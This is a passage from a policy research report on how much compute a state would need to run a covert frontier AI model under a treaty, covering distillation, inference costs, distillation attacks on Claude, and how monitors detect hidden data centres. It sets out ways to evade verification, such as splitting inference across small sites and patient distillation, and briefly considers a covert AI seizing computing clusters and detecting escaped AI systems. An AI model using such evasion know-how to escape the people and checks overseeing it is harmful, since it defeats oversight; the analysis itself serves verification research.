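If the state reuses its training cluster to run the model, monitors get more time to find that cluster but no new site to look for. A cluster that had to stay hidden for 100 days of training now has to stay hidden for as long as the state uses the model.

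### How much each route needs

The best evidence is for AI research, but even that consists of one forecaster's estimates. Dean estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used an average of about 1,000 H100s to run models that assisted its own staff and about 10,000 for research experiments. He forecast that the leading company in early 2027 would use 400,000 H100-equivalents for AI researchers and about a million for their experiments. He calls this part of his forecast exploratory and a best guess.

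Dean also expects those 400,000 H100-equivalents to run 300,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion parameters, at 230 tokens per second each. This seems too optimistic, because he bases it on memory bandwidth, and the arithmetic would take more than three times the chips' rated 16-bit speed. Even at 4-bit precision, where chips can in principle do four times as many operations per second, they would have to run at nearly 90 per cent of that higher speed. At 20 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, the formula gives about 17,000 copies.

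The split between agents and experiments is more useful here. Dean keeps the agents at 6 per cent of the company's computing throughout 2027, because adding more would take chips from the experiments they need to run. He gives experiments 35 per cent by the end of the year. An AI researcher is of limited use if it can't test its ideas, so a state that takes this route needs many more chips than it takes to run the model.

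Economic production needs many chips because the benefit comes from volume. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that half an hour on an H100 can replace an hour of expert labour, though only on tasks that models can already do. At that ratio, a state with a workforce the size of America's, about 170 million people, would need about 200,000 H100s running day and night to add the equivalent of 1 per cent to it. By the formula it would need 85,000, if each agent did the work of one person.

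Estimates of how many AI workers existing hardware can support differ widely. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimate tens of millions for OpenAI alone, on a narrow set of tasks. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates only 6.8 million for the whole world. Some of the gap probably comes from method, since Denain and colleagues start from OpenAI's hardware, while one of 01.me's three methods starts from what customers pay. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* calculates that fully automating remote work would at least double the size of the economy, but a state would need a much more capable model for that, and presumably far more chips than a covert project could have.

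There seem to be no published estimates of how much computing a state would need for the other three routes. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the Washington think tank SCSP, finds that large new AI data centres in China serve military applications. It also finds that at least 88 of the 856 organisations involved in the buildout have documented ties to the armed forces, the defence industry or entities under American sanctions. The report shows that the Chinese military wants computing power, but not how much a given campaign or weapon design takes.

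As a rough estimate, a thousand agents working around the clock on cyber operations or military plans, at 50 tokens per second each, would need 50 H100-equivalents by the formula. Based on SemiAnalysis's measurements, they would need about 460 H200s or 6,000 H100s. An intelligence service using the model to read a billion 100-token messages a day would need to process about 1.2 million tokens per second, which would take roughly 1,200 H100-equivalents by the formula. Writing a million propaganda posts of the same length each day would take one or two, although in practice the model would need a few more to fit in memory.

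| Route | Plausible need, in H100-equivalents unless stated | Basis | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | About 10,000 to more than a million, mostly for experiments | Dean's estimates for 2024 and early 2027 | High: they concern private companies' internal use, and the upper figure is for a company in a race |
| Cyber operations | 50 by the formula, or up to 6,000 actual H100s, per thousand agents | Formula and SemiAnalysis | Very high: the number of agents a campaign needs is unknown |
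| Military research and planning | The same for planning; more if weapons research needs large simulations | Formula and SemiAnalysis; Strider and SCSP document military use but not its scale | Very high |
| Economic production | About 85,000 to 200,000 for each 1 per cent added to a workforce the size of America's | Formula and Milkweed | High: applies only to tasks that models can already do |
| Intelligence or persuasion | About 1,200 to read a billion short messages a day; a handful to write a million posts | Formula | High: a smaller model might do most of the sorting |

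Premise 2, that strategic use needs a large footprint or has large effects, therefore looks reasonable for economic production and for AI research at the pace of a leading company. It looks weak for intelligence, cyber operations and military planning, where a few hundred or a few thousand chips might be enough. A state would still struggle to do much within the draft treaty's limit of about 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents per site. By the formula, 16 H100-equivalents would run 320 agents, but by SemiAnalysis's figures, 16 actual H100s would run only two or three copies of DeepSeek's model at 50 tokens per second.

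### Why the same chips can be worth more or less

How much advantage these numbers represent depends on what the other side can run. Heim points out in the ChinaTalk interview that ten times a competitor's computing power means, in effect, ten times as many AI employees. A small hidden project would compare poorly. Dean expected the world to have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and 100,000 hidden chips would be a thousandth of that. If the hidden model were about as good as everyone else's, the extra labour would make little difference to the state that held it.

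*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, has the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under its main proposal, Plan A, they keep building chips, put them in data centres that both sides can inspect, and let everyone use increasingly strong AI. Plan S is a stricter and longer halt. In an online discussion, a critic suggested a version of Plan S in which governments also destroy many existing chips and the factories that make them. One of the scenario's writers replied that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs "doesn't really confer much geostrategic advantage in Plan A" but might in Plan S.

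The writer imagines 2040 after such a dismantling. People have learned to live without computers, and talks on how to restart AI development are making no progress. The covert project has made its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient since 2030 and is a few years from fully automating AI research. Its chips haven't improved, but nobody else has anything that can compete with them. The writer adds that it isn't obvious which plan would do better.

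Another estimate from the same project suggests that hidden computing gives little advantage when rivals have plenty. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), AI Futures Project calculates that a state hiding 1.5 per cent of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is a much bigger project than one with 100,000 GPUs, since a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a median estimate that China could divert 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The calculation also depends on Plan A's effort to make AI advance mainly through more chips, which a covert project can't easily get, and to hold back new algorithms, which it could copy.

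The critic thinks the opposite, that a covert model would give a state more of an advantage in a world full of data centres, robots and drones than in a dismantled one. Where those machines already exist, a state with a secretly built, smarter AI could use it to plan the seizure of a few per cent of the large clusters, and then connect it to the machines. In a dismantled world, the state would first have to build the robots and factories, probably in view of everyone else. Its hidden chips would also be wearing out, as the critic believes most GPUs fail after about five years.

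The writer and the critic assume different kinds of advantage. The writer's case for Plan A is strongest if the covert model resembles the permitted ones, so that it mainly adds more labour. The critic's case depends on the covert model being so much better than the permitted ones that a state could use it to take control of other computing. The number of chips the state started with would then matter much less. Plan A makes such a large lead harder to gain, because everyone's AI keeps improving, but it also leaves more computing for a state to seize if it does gain one.

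The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues falls between these cases. Under it, other states could respond to a covert model with large numbers of lawful agents, but not with a much stronger model of their own. They could outnumber the covert model in activities where the number of agents matters, such as economic production. They would have more trouble if the covert model could find software flaws that no number of permitted agents would find. A few hundred chips might then be enough to give the cheater an advantage.

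## How far can distillation and cheaper inference shrink that need?

The fleet of 200,000 agents needed 10,000 H100-equivalents because each agent ran a model with 100 billion active parameters. If a model with 10 billion active parameters could do the same work, then by the same formula the state could generate the same 10 million tokens per second with only 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 125 servers. These would draw about 1.4 megawatts instead of 14.

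Memory limits would make the saving smaller in practice. Each chip would serve 200 agents instead of 20 and would have to hold the record of every agent's conversation. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Ten billion weights at 8-bit precision take up 10 gigabytes, which leaves 350 megabytes per agent. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of about this size, stores roughly 130 kilobytes per token, so each agent could keep only about 2,700 tokens in memory, or a few pages of text. Agents that work on long documents or large programs would need more chips.

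### How each saving works

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher answers a large set of questions and the student learns to reproduce the answers. A student trained this way never practises recovering from its own mistakes, and those mistakes add up over a long task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a remedy called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores them token by token.

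Distillation can require little data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the amount for DeepSeek's R1 at around 4 billion tokens, which the fleet of 10,000 chips would generate in about seven minutes. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a 10-billion-parameter student on that text would take about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in under half a day. That total is far below the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues begins to require approval. The student must already be a competent model, but a state could start from one of the many open models.

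Sometimes the student needs no training. In *D-Skill*, Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026) compared how a teacher and a student handled the same tasks, turned the differences into written lessons, and gave the student those lessons to read before each new task. This closed 75 to 95 per cent of the gap between the two models on spreadsheet work, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles. When both models came from the same family, the teacher cost 5.7 to 8.3 times as much per task as the student.

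Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, save arithmetic by dividing most of their weights into groups and using only a few groups for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size. The chips still have to hold every weight, so sparsity helps an operator with many chips more than one with few. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that among open models, sparse ones tended to be the cheapest way to get high scores on a graduate-level science test, while dense ones were cheapest for low scores. They caution that the sparse models were often newer and may have had other advantages.

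Lower precision means storing each weight in fewer bits. At 16 bits, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 1.3 terabytes, which requires the memory of 17 H100s. At 4 bits they would fit on five, with a little memory left for conversations, though the rounding loses some accuracy. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so on that chip going from 8 bits to 4 saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

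Batching, or serving many requests at once, offers a large fleet little further gain, since the 20 per cent utilisation in the example already depends on it. Better chips offer more. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given level of hardware performance falls by 30 per cent a year, but a covert project benefits only if it can get new chips without attracting attention. It can, however, install better software on the chips it already has.

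### What small models lose

Epoch AI compares R1 with four students that DeepSeek made from it. The students are dense models, and R1 is sparse.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
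| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32B student needs nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1, so its main advantage is that it fits on one H100. A tenfold cut in arithmetic, as in the example, would require a student with 3.7 billion parameters, which falls between the last two rows. It would still do well on the easier mathematics but would lose between a third and two-thirds of R1's score on the competition problems. Students made with newer methods may do better.

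Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably preserve a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, but doubts that a student a hundred times smaller could match its teacher across that range. Much larger savings are possible for narrow skills. Small models also tend to be worse at recalling facts because they have less room to store them.

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) collects evidence that a student model may match its teacher's test score while becoming worse at judging its own certainty, checking its work, recovering from errors and handling rare cases. In one study Wang cites, the performance of distilled programming models dropped by up to 285 per cent more than their teachers' did when researchers altered the inputs to cause mistakes. A ministry can tolerate such weaknesses when sorting intercepted messages, but they are more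 serious in military planning, because nobody can test a plan before a war.

A very strong covert model may also be a poor teacher for a very small student. *SOD* (2026) reports that, under ordinary on-policy distillation, a student with 0.6 billion parameters did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. But the larger teacher became the better one under a revised method that gave less weight to unreliable guidance.

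### How fast the cost of a given ability falls

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year from April 2024 to November 2025. The price fell fastest for the highest scores, by a factor of 31 per year on the science test, and slowest for the lowest, by a factor of 1.7. The faster decline at the top makes monitoring harder, since a covert model would presumably be valuable for the abilities needed to reach the highest scores. The study's programming data were too sparse to show whether prices fell at all.

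Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by 5 to 10 times per year. For example, scoring about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million with a newer model that December. The newer model was more expensive per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices were falling by 9 to 900 times per year, but that estimate used the price per token and so missed the growing number of tokens that newer models use.

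Prices are an imperfect guide to how many chips a covert project needs, because they also reflect competition between companies. Gundlach and colleagues try to correct for this by looking only at open models, which any company can run, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. After these corrections, prices still fall about threefold per year because of better methods. At that rate, the fleet of 10,000 chips would shrink to about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two. But part of the improvement comes from training better small models, so a covert project would have to keep training to get all of it.

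The gap between a company's best and cheapest models shows how much a state could save by using a slightly less capable model. In November 2026, *Meta*, a comparison of Meta's models by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, gave Muse Wonder 44 points on a combined index of ability and Muse Ember 36. Wonder cost $6.95 per task and Ember $0.14, about a fiftieth as much. Meta sets those prices, so the difference in computing may be smaller or larger. The loss of ability can also be much greater. In August, on an older version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Meta's 30-billion-parameter open model at 35 and its flagship at the time at 57.

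Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that models running on consumer hardware match the performance of the best models within a year. If an agreement froze other states' models, a covert model could still be ahead of them after a year, and by then its distilled successor might need very little hardware. Benchmarks tend to overstate how capable distilled models are, though, so the real delay is probably longer.

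### Why the hardest work may stay expensive

Cheaper tokens don't reduce the number of chips the state needs if it uses more tokens, and it has good reasons to use more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested up to 12 leading models with as many as 100 million tokens per attempt. It found large gains in cybersecurity and on difficult mathematics and software tasks, but little gain on medical questions. Newer models usually gained more from the large budgets.

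AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, across cyber and software tasks, the number of tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to human working time, or somewhat more slowly. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. AISI says a minute's task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's millions and a week's billions. The figure for a week looks high, because under a proportional rise a 40-hour week would take 40 times as many tokens as an hour, or perhaps a few hundred million.

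The number of chips needed to do an hour of human work depends partly on whether an agent's costs rise faster than the length of its task. Toby Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the growing length of the tasks AI can do tells us little about automation unless we know what those tasks cost, and that the cost of the longest may be rising exponentially. But if tokens rise only in proportion to the time a human would need, each hour of human work still takes about the same number of chips, whether agents do it in short tasks or long ones.

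The need for chips rises much faster when a state wants better results on the same task. In its cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of tokens added about the same amount to the success rate. If a doubling adds five percentage points, for instance, going from 50 to 70 per cent takes 16 times as many tokens, which more than cancels a tenfold cut in computing from using a smaller model. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds that four agent systems kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, but that beyond a certain point each tenfold increase added less than the one before.

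A small model also can't always make up for its size by thinking longer. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two models with 32 billion parameters did best on competition mathematics at about 12,000 tokens and got worse beyond that. Running many attempts side by side is another option, but McFadyen and colleagues found that it helped least in tasks such as software engineering, where the model works step by step inside a computer system.

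These pressures help explain why the cost of running the best available model on a test rose by 3 to 18 times per year in Gundlach and colleagues' data, while the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. Which trend applies to a covert project depends on whether its rivals' models keep improving. If the agreement freezes those models, the state needs only a fixed level of ability to stay ahead, and that level gets cheaper over time. If the agreement lets them improve, the state has to keep spending more.

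A state could still supply enough compute for even the most demanding of these tasks. By the formula, one H100-equivalent running the 100-billion-parameter model handles about 86 million tokens a day. A thousand attempts a day at something like The Last Ones, with 30 million tokens each, would take about 350 H100-equivalents. The measurements on DeepSeek's model suggest that actual H100s would probably process fewer tokens, so more would be needed, but the number would still be small compared with the number in the cluster that trained the model.

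### Distilling across the boundary of an agreement

A state can also distil someone else's model, and so gain abilities without the large training run that monitors are looking for. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its model Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax.

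Anthropic could see the campaigns because every request passed through its service. Some accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. IP addresses and other data attached to the requests pointed to particular laboratories, and in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had noticed some of the same actors. Anthropic has a commercial interest here and supports the export controls that it says these campaigns undermine, but its published account of the evidence is fairly specific.

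A more patient distiller might escape notice. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that rate, the 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1 would take only about 520,000 exchanges. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) points out that one prompt reveals almost nothing by itself and an honest researcher can look like a distiller. Lee's detector separated abusive from normal sessions almost perfectly in simulated data, but seemed far less accurate when judged by the incomplete labels a company's staff would have. A company may therefore find it hard to know how much abuse its detector misses.

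A state that distilled its own covert model would leave none of these traces, because the teacher and student could run in the same building, with no foreign accounts, payments or rival company keeping records. Anthropic acknowledges that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The state would also gain more this way, since distilling a rival's permitted model mostly helps it catch up with that rival, whereas distilling its own could let it use a more advanced model with less computing power.

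A smaller model also makes it easier to do without outside cloud companies, and a distilled model that fits on a single server makes it cheap to do so. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. In *Signals in the Noise*, they regard traffic to the companies that run models as the most reliable sign in a computer network, but add that the outside traces shrink as a system moves from the cloud to its owner's machines.

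### Which uses need fewer chips

The need for chips falls most for narrow, repetitive work in which mistakes are tolerable. A model with a tenth of the active parameters would need about 120 H100-equivalents to read a billion short messages a day, instead of 1,200. Propaganda already needed only a handful of chips. Economic production would also need fewer where the jobs are routine, with the requirement falling from about 85,000 H100-equivalents to 8,500 for each 1 per cent added to a workforce the size of America's, though that is still a large installation.

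The need shrinks less for finding unknown flaws in well-defended software. Small models are weakest on hard problems, and AISI found that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, as it can when testing an attack. A state would probably keep the full model for this and use any savings to run longer attempts. Military planning also calls for the strongest model, but planners get little feedback before a war, so extra tokens may help them less. Neither use needs many chips even without these savings.

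A state can also mix models. GitHub's Copilot Fusion divides programming work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. According to Artificial Analysis, it scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at half the cost per task. A covert project could similarly use a distilled student for the routine steps of an operation and the full model for the difficult ones.

Distillation and more efficient inference help AI research least, because most of its chips run experiments. In Dean's forecast for early 2027, running the AI researchers on a tenth of the compute would save 360,000 of the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that they and their experiments use, or about a quarter. Some experiments are mostly inference and would also need fewer chips, but a distilled model doing research needs as many chips as any other to test a new way of training a large model.

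## Could monitors find a hidden data centre that runs the model?

A state that runs a covert model outside its declared data centres has to house, power and cool the chips. How visible this is depends mostly on the size of the site. Three sizes from the earlier estimates cover the range: the 400-megawatt training cluster, the 14-megawatt site for the fleet of 200,000 agents, and the 1.4-megawatt site that might be enough if those agents ran a distilled model.

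Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical cost at $30 billion per gigawatt, so these sites would cost about $12 billion, $420 million and $42 million. A large state could probably fit the two smaller sums into a secret defence budget easily.

Under a limit on unmonitored chips like the one in the draft treaty, monitors have to find an undeclared site and learn enough about what is inside to justify an inspection, but they don't need to know which model it runs.

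### Construction and cooling

Building a large data centre is hard to hide from satellites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, during which anyone with satellite images can see the land being cleared, the foundations laid and the roof put on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Fenced construction yards appear in an image from May 2024, five months before the developer announced the project. In April 2025 the developer said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations.

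But the analyst knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers this kind of imagery poorly suited to finding unknown data centres or to monitoring one that is already running, when the only visible change may be the cars outside. Its study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, partly because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings. Those sites might need little visible construction.

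After construction, the best outward sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten find that this sign weakens as a site gets smaller. By their figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but give off about 10 megawatts of heat. Removing that heat requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Cooling towers usually serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A small building with a row of cooling towers is therefore unusual enough to investigate.

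A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, which are long metal boxes also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like ordinary commercial air conditioning.

The evidence that satellites can detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts comes from a single test. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. A 14-megawatt site would be only just above that threshold. The test also didn't account for deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that published research doesn't reflect. But they think monitors can't rule out that a state is hiding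 sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger size difficult to conceal.

Recognising a data centre also doesn't show what it is used for. Scher and Thiergart think monitors are unlikely to be able to tell AI data centres from others in satellite images. Infrared images may help show that a data centre is in use, because the chips run constantly and the building may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. But any building with machinery that runs day and night would presumably look similar.

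Building underground would hide most of these signs, but the builders would still have to dig and the heat would still have to come out somewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest using the methods governments already have for detecting underground construction. Sensors can also pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, but only from nearby, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

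### Electricity

Data centres use a lot of electricity at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. However, many other businesses use electricity in the same way as data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The average mine could draw about five times as much as the 14-megawatt site. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. Customers with similar usage at about 1 megawatt include large hospitals, cold stores and telephone exchanges, and at 0.1 megawatts the United States alone has millions of them.

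Electricity records belong to the companies that supply the power, so foreign monitors would need their cooperation, and a cheating government could block it. The records also leave out any power that a site generates for itself. But generators can be easy to spot. In Memphis, Tennessee, the company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, and photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35 there in spring 2025. Colossus draws about 300 megawatts, so a 14-megawatt site would need far fewer turbines and might look like a factory with its own power supply.

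Electricity records are most useful when combined with images. A building that looks like a warehouse from above may draw far more power than a warehouse needs, so a state hiding a data centre would have to disguise both its appearance and its power use.

### Chips, suppliers and staff

Chips are easiest to track when they are new, because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip and follow it to a declared data centre.

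Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of these are probably in ordinary server rooms, but the 14-megawatt site would need only 1% of them.

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how well buyers can avoid scrutiny. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in breach of American export controls, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 of these. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion. One order of about 2,400 chips was large enough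 to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia, though Epoch AI still includes it in its tally of alleged smuggling. A vendor described companies ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time, so the purchases for a site of 1,000 would hardly stand out.

Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of the smuggling has been detected, but puts the possible range at 10 to 80 per cent. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so its estimate of total smuggling is more an informed guess than a measurement. Smuggling is also an imperfect guide to cheating on a treaty, because a government hiding chips from other governments wouldn't need to advertise. Selling these chips is legal within China, so the sellers could advertise, and journalists found dozens of them.

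Baker and colleagues point out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, and that the suppliers' public statements and private documents could reveal hidden sites. They also suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the designs of nuclear plants. Inspectors for AI would similarly check that a declared data centre has no hidden room for an undeclared cluster.

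In *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*, Bloomberg used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to uncover plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts, most of them in a single compound. But these were commercial projects that needed permits and bidders, and a secret state project would presumably publish no tenders. It could also pass for a commercial site, because China is building a national network of more than 250 AI data centres, according to Strider's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025).

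Tip-offs from staff are the only detection method with no clear minimum site size. Smaller sites have fewer potential informants, but a single technician can reveal a site that satellites would miss.

| Sign | 400-megawatt campus | 14-megawatt site | 1.4-megawatt site | Innocent facilities that look similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Obvious for a year or more | Possibly none, if it uses an existing building | Little or none | Warehouses, factories |
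| Cooling and heat | Obvious | Unusual for a small building | Ordinary | Large factories and offices; at the smallest size, hospitals and hotels |
| Electricity | Obvious to the supplier | Noticeable, but shared with many other customers | Ordinary | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters; at the smallest size, cold stores |
| Chip purchases | Very hard to hide | Some chance of discovery | Hard to notice | Purchases by cloud companies |
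| Staff | Many potential informants | Fewer | Very few | Any data centre |

### What open-source trackers find

Epoch AI's public database gives an idea of how much outsiders can find without spies or access to the sites. In early December 2026 it covered 96 AI data centres with 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Epoch AI estimated that these held 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten, using earlier data, had put the database's coverage at 15 per cent of leading AI chips.

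The researchers usually begin with a lead from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or another database. They then search satellite images for three features that together distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for recently cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident, as when they were examining a Meta data centre in a business park and came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

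They can also estimate a site's power from its cooling fans. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. When they could compare an estimate with another value, it was between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. The method depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

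Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites under 100 megawatts may escape notice, and that together they could hold a significant amount of computing power. It also acknowledges that it often can't tell which company is using a data centre, and that it struggles with Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. This suggests that the 10-megawatt limit is not very dependable, since one of these buildings could hold more chips than the 14-megawatt site and still lack visible fans, the most useful sign. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as newer chips use more power in less space.

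The 46 per cent figure is hard to convert into a probability of finding a hidden site. The researchers concentrate on the biggest sites and on those that opened in 2024 or later, so much of what they leave out may be easy to find. But most of their leads come from people who had no reason to keep quiet. A 400-megawatt campus would probably be exposed whatever its owner did, because few AI data centres are that large. The fifth-largest in the database, in Malaysia, has 473 megawatts of computing equipment. The database provides very little evidence about sites of 14 megawatts and none about sites of 1.4 megawatts.

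### Why inference is easier to hide than training

In ordinary training, all the chips work on the same set of weights and have to combine their results after every step. This requires very fast links, so it is most efficient to put the chips in one place. A finished model doesn't have to run in one place, because each group of servers can hold its own copy of the weights and run its own agents without exchanging anything with the other groups.

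The state could therefore divide its 10,000 chips among ten sites of 1.4 megawatts each, or a hundred sites of 0.14 megawatts, and lose little output. The SGLang Team's efficient set-up needed only 96 H100s. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates, a single 14-megawatt site would be near the limit of what satellites can pick out, while a site with a hundred chips would have no distinctive outward sign.

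Communications would also reveal little. The whole fleet generates 10 million tokens per second, or 40 megabytes per second at about four bytes per token. That is about a third of the capacity of a one-gigabit internet connection. Training is similarly hard to detect through signals intelligence, because the heaviest traffic stays inside the building.

The contrast between training and inference is weakening as engineers learn to train models over slower links. Koopmanschap and Barten count this among the trends that will make any limit on computing power harder to enforce. If states can train across many small sites, training, like inference, will no longer need the large campus that makes it comparatively easy to find.

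Splitting the work across sites gives monitors more to find, since each extra site adds deliveries, a building and people who know about it. Suppose each site has a 2 per cent chance of exposure in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one exposure that year is then 18 per cent with ten sites and 87 per cent with a hundred. These numbers are illustrative, and a few racks in a back room may well carry less risk than a purpose-built site. But one exposed site would be enough to prove a violation, even if the others kept running.

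Baker and colleagues write that site searches work less well when a state spreads its work over small clusters, but that whistleblower programmes and chain-of-custody checks, which follow each chip from one holder to the next, could still be effective. If 10,000 chips are missing from the records, a chain-of-custody check could reveal the gap whether the chips are in one building or a hundred.

### How many chips a state could keep back

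In *Plan A*, the main proposal of the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. In a supplement on covert AI projects, the AI Futures Project estimates that a Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

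In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The median is about 0.75 per cent of that total, and the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, or 0.1 to 1.4 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's figure of 1.5 per cent for chips that might stay hidden is slightly above the top of that range.

These figures assume that China is competent at diverting chips and that the United States is competent at carrying out the policies in Plan A. Those policies include joint control of the supply of new chips and a search for existing ones through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. With a longer head start, China could presumably divert more. "Unambiguous" is also a demanding standard, because the United States could have strong suspicions well before it had proof, as it may have had with the 9M729 missile.

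The median is also an estimate of what China could hold when the deal begins, before any later detection. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller covert project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 per cent of the world total. One of the writers thinks other states would very likely discover a project of that size eventually, even without the better verification technology expected by 2040 in the scenario, but is less sure of this. The writers had different intuitions about covert projects and say they remain substantially uncertain.

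Current chip records are much worse than the AI Futures Project's estimate requires. The chips smuggled into China through 2025 came to roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and the million or so unaccounted for in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures are about 5 per cent of all leading AI chips. Neither number measures how much a state could keep hidden from a determined search, since nobody has yet carried one out. But the project's range is plausible only if governments get much better at tracking chips before a deal takes effect.

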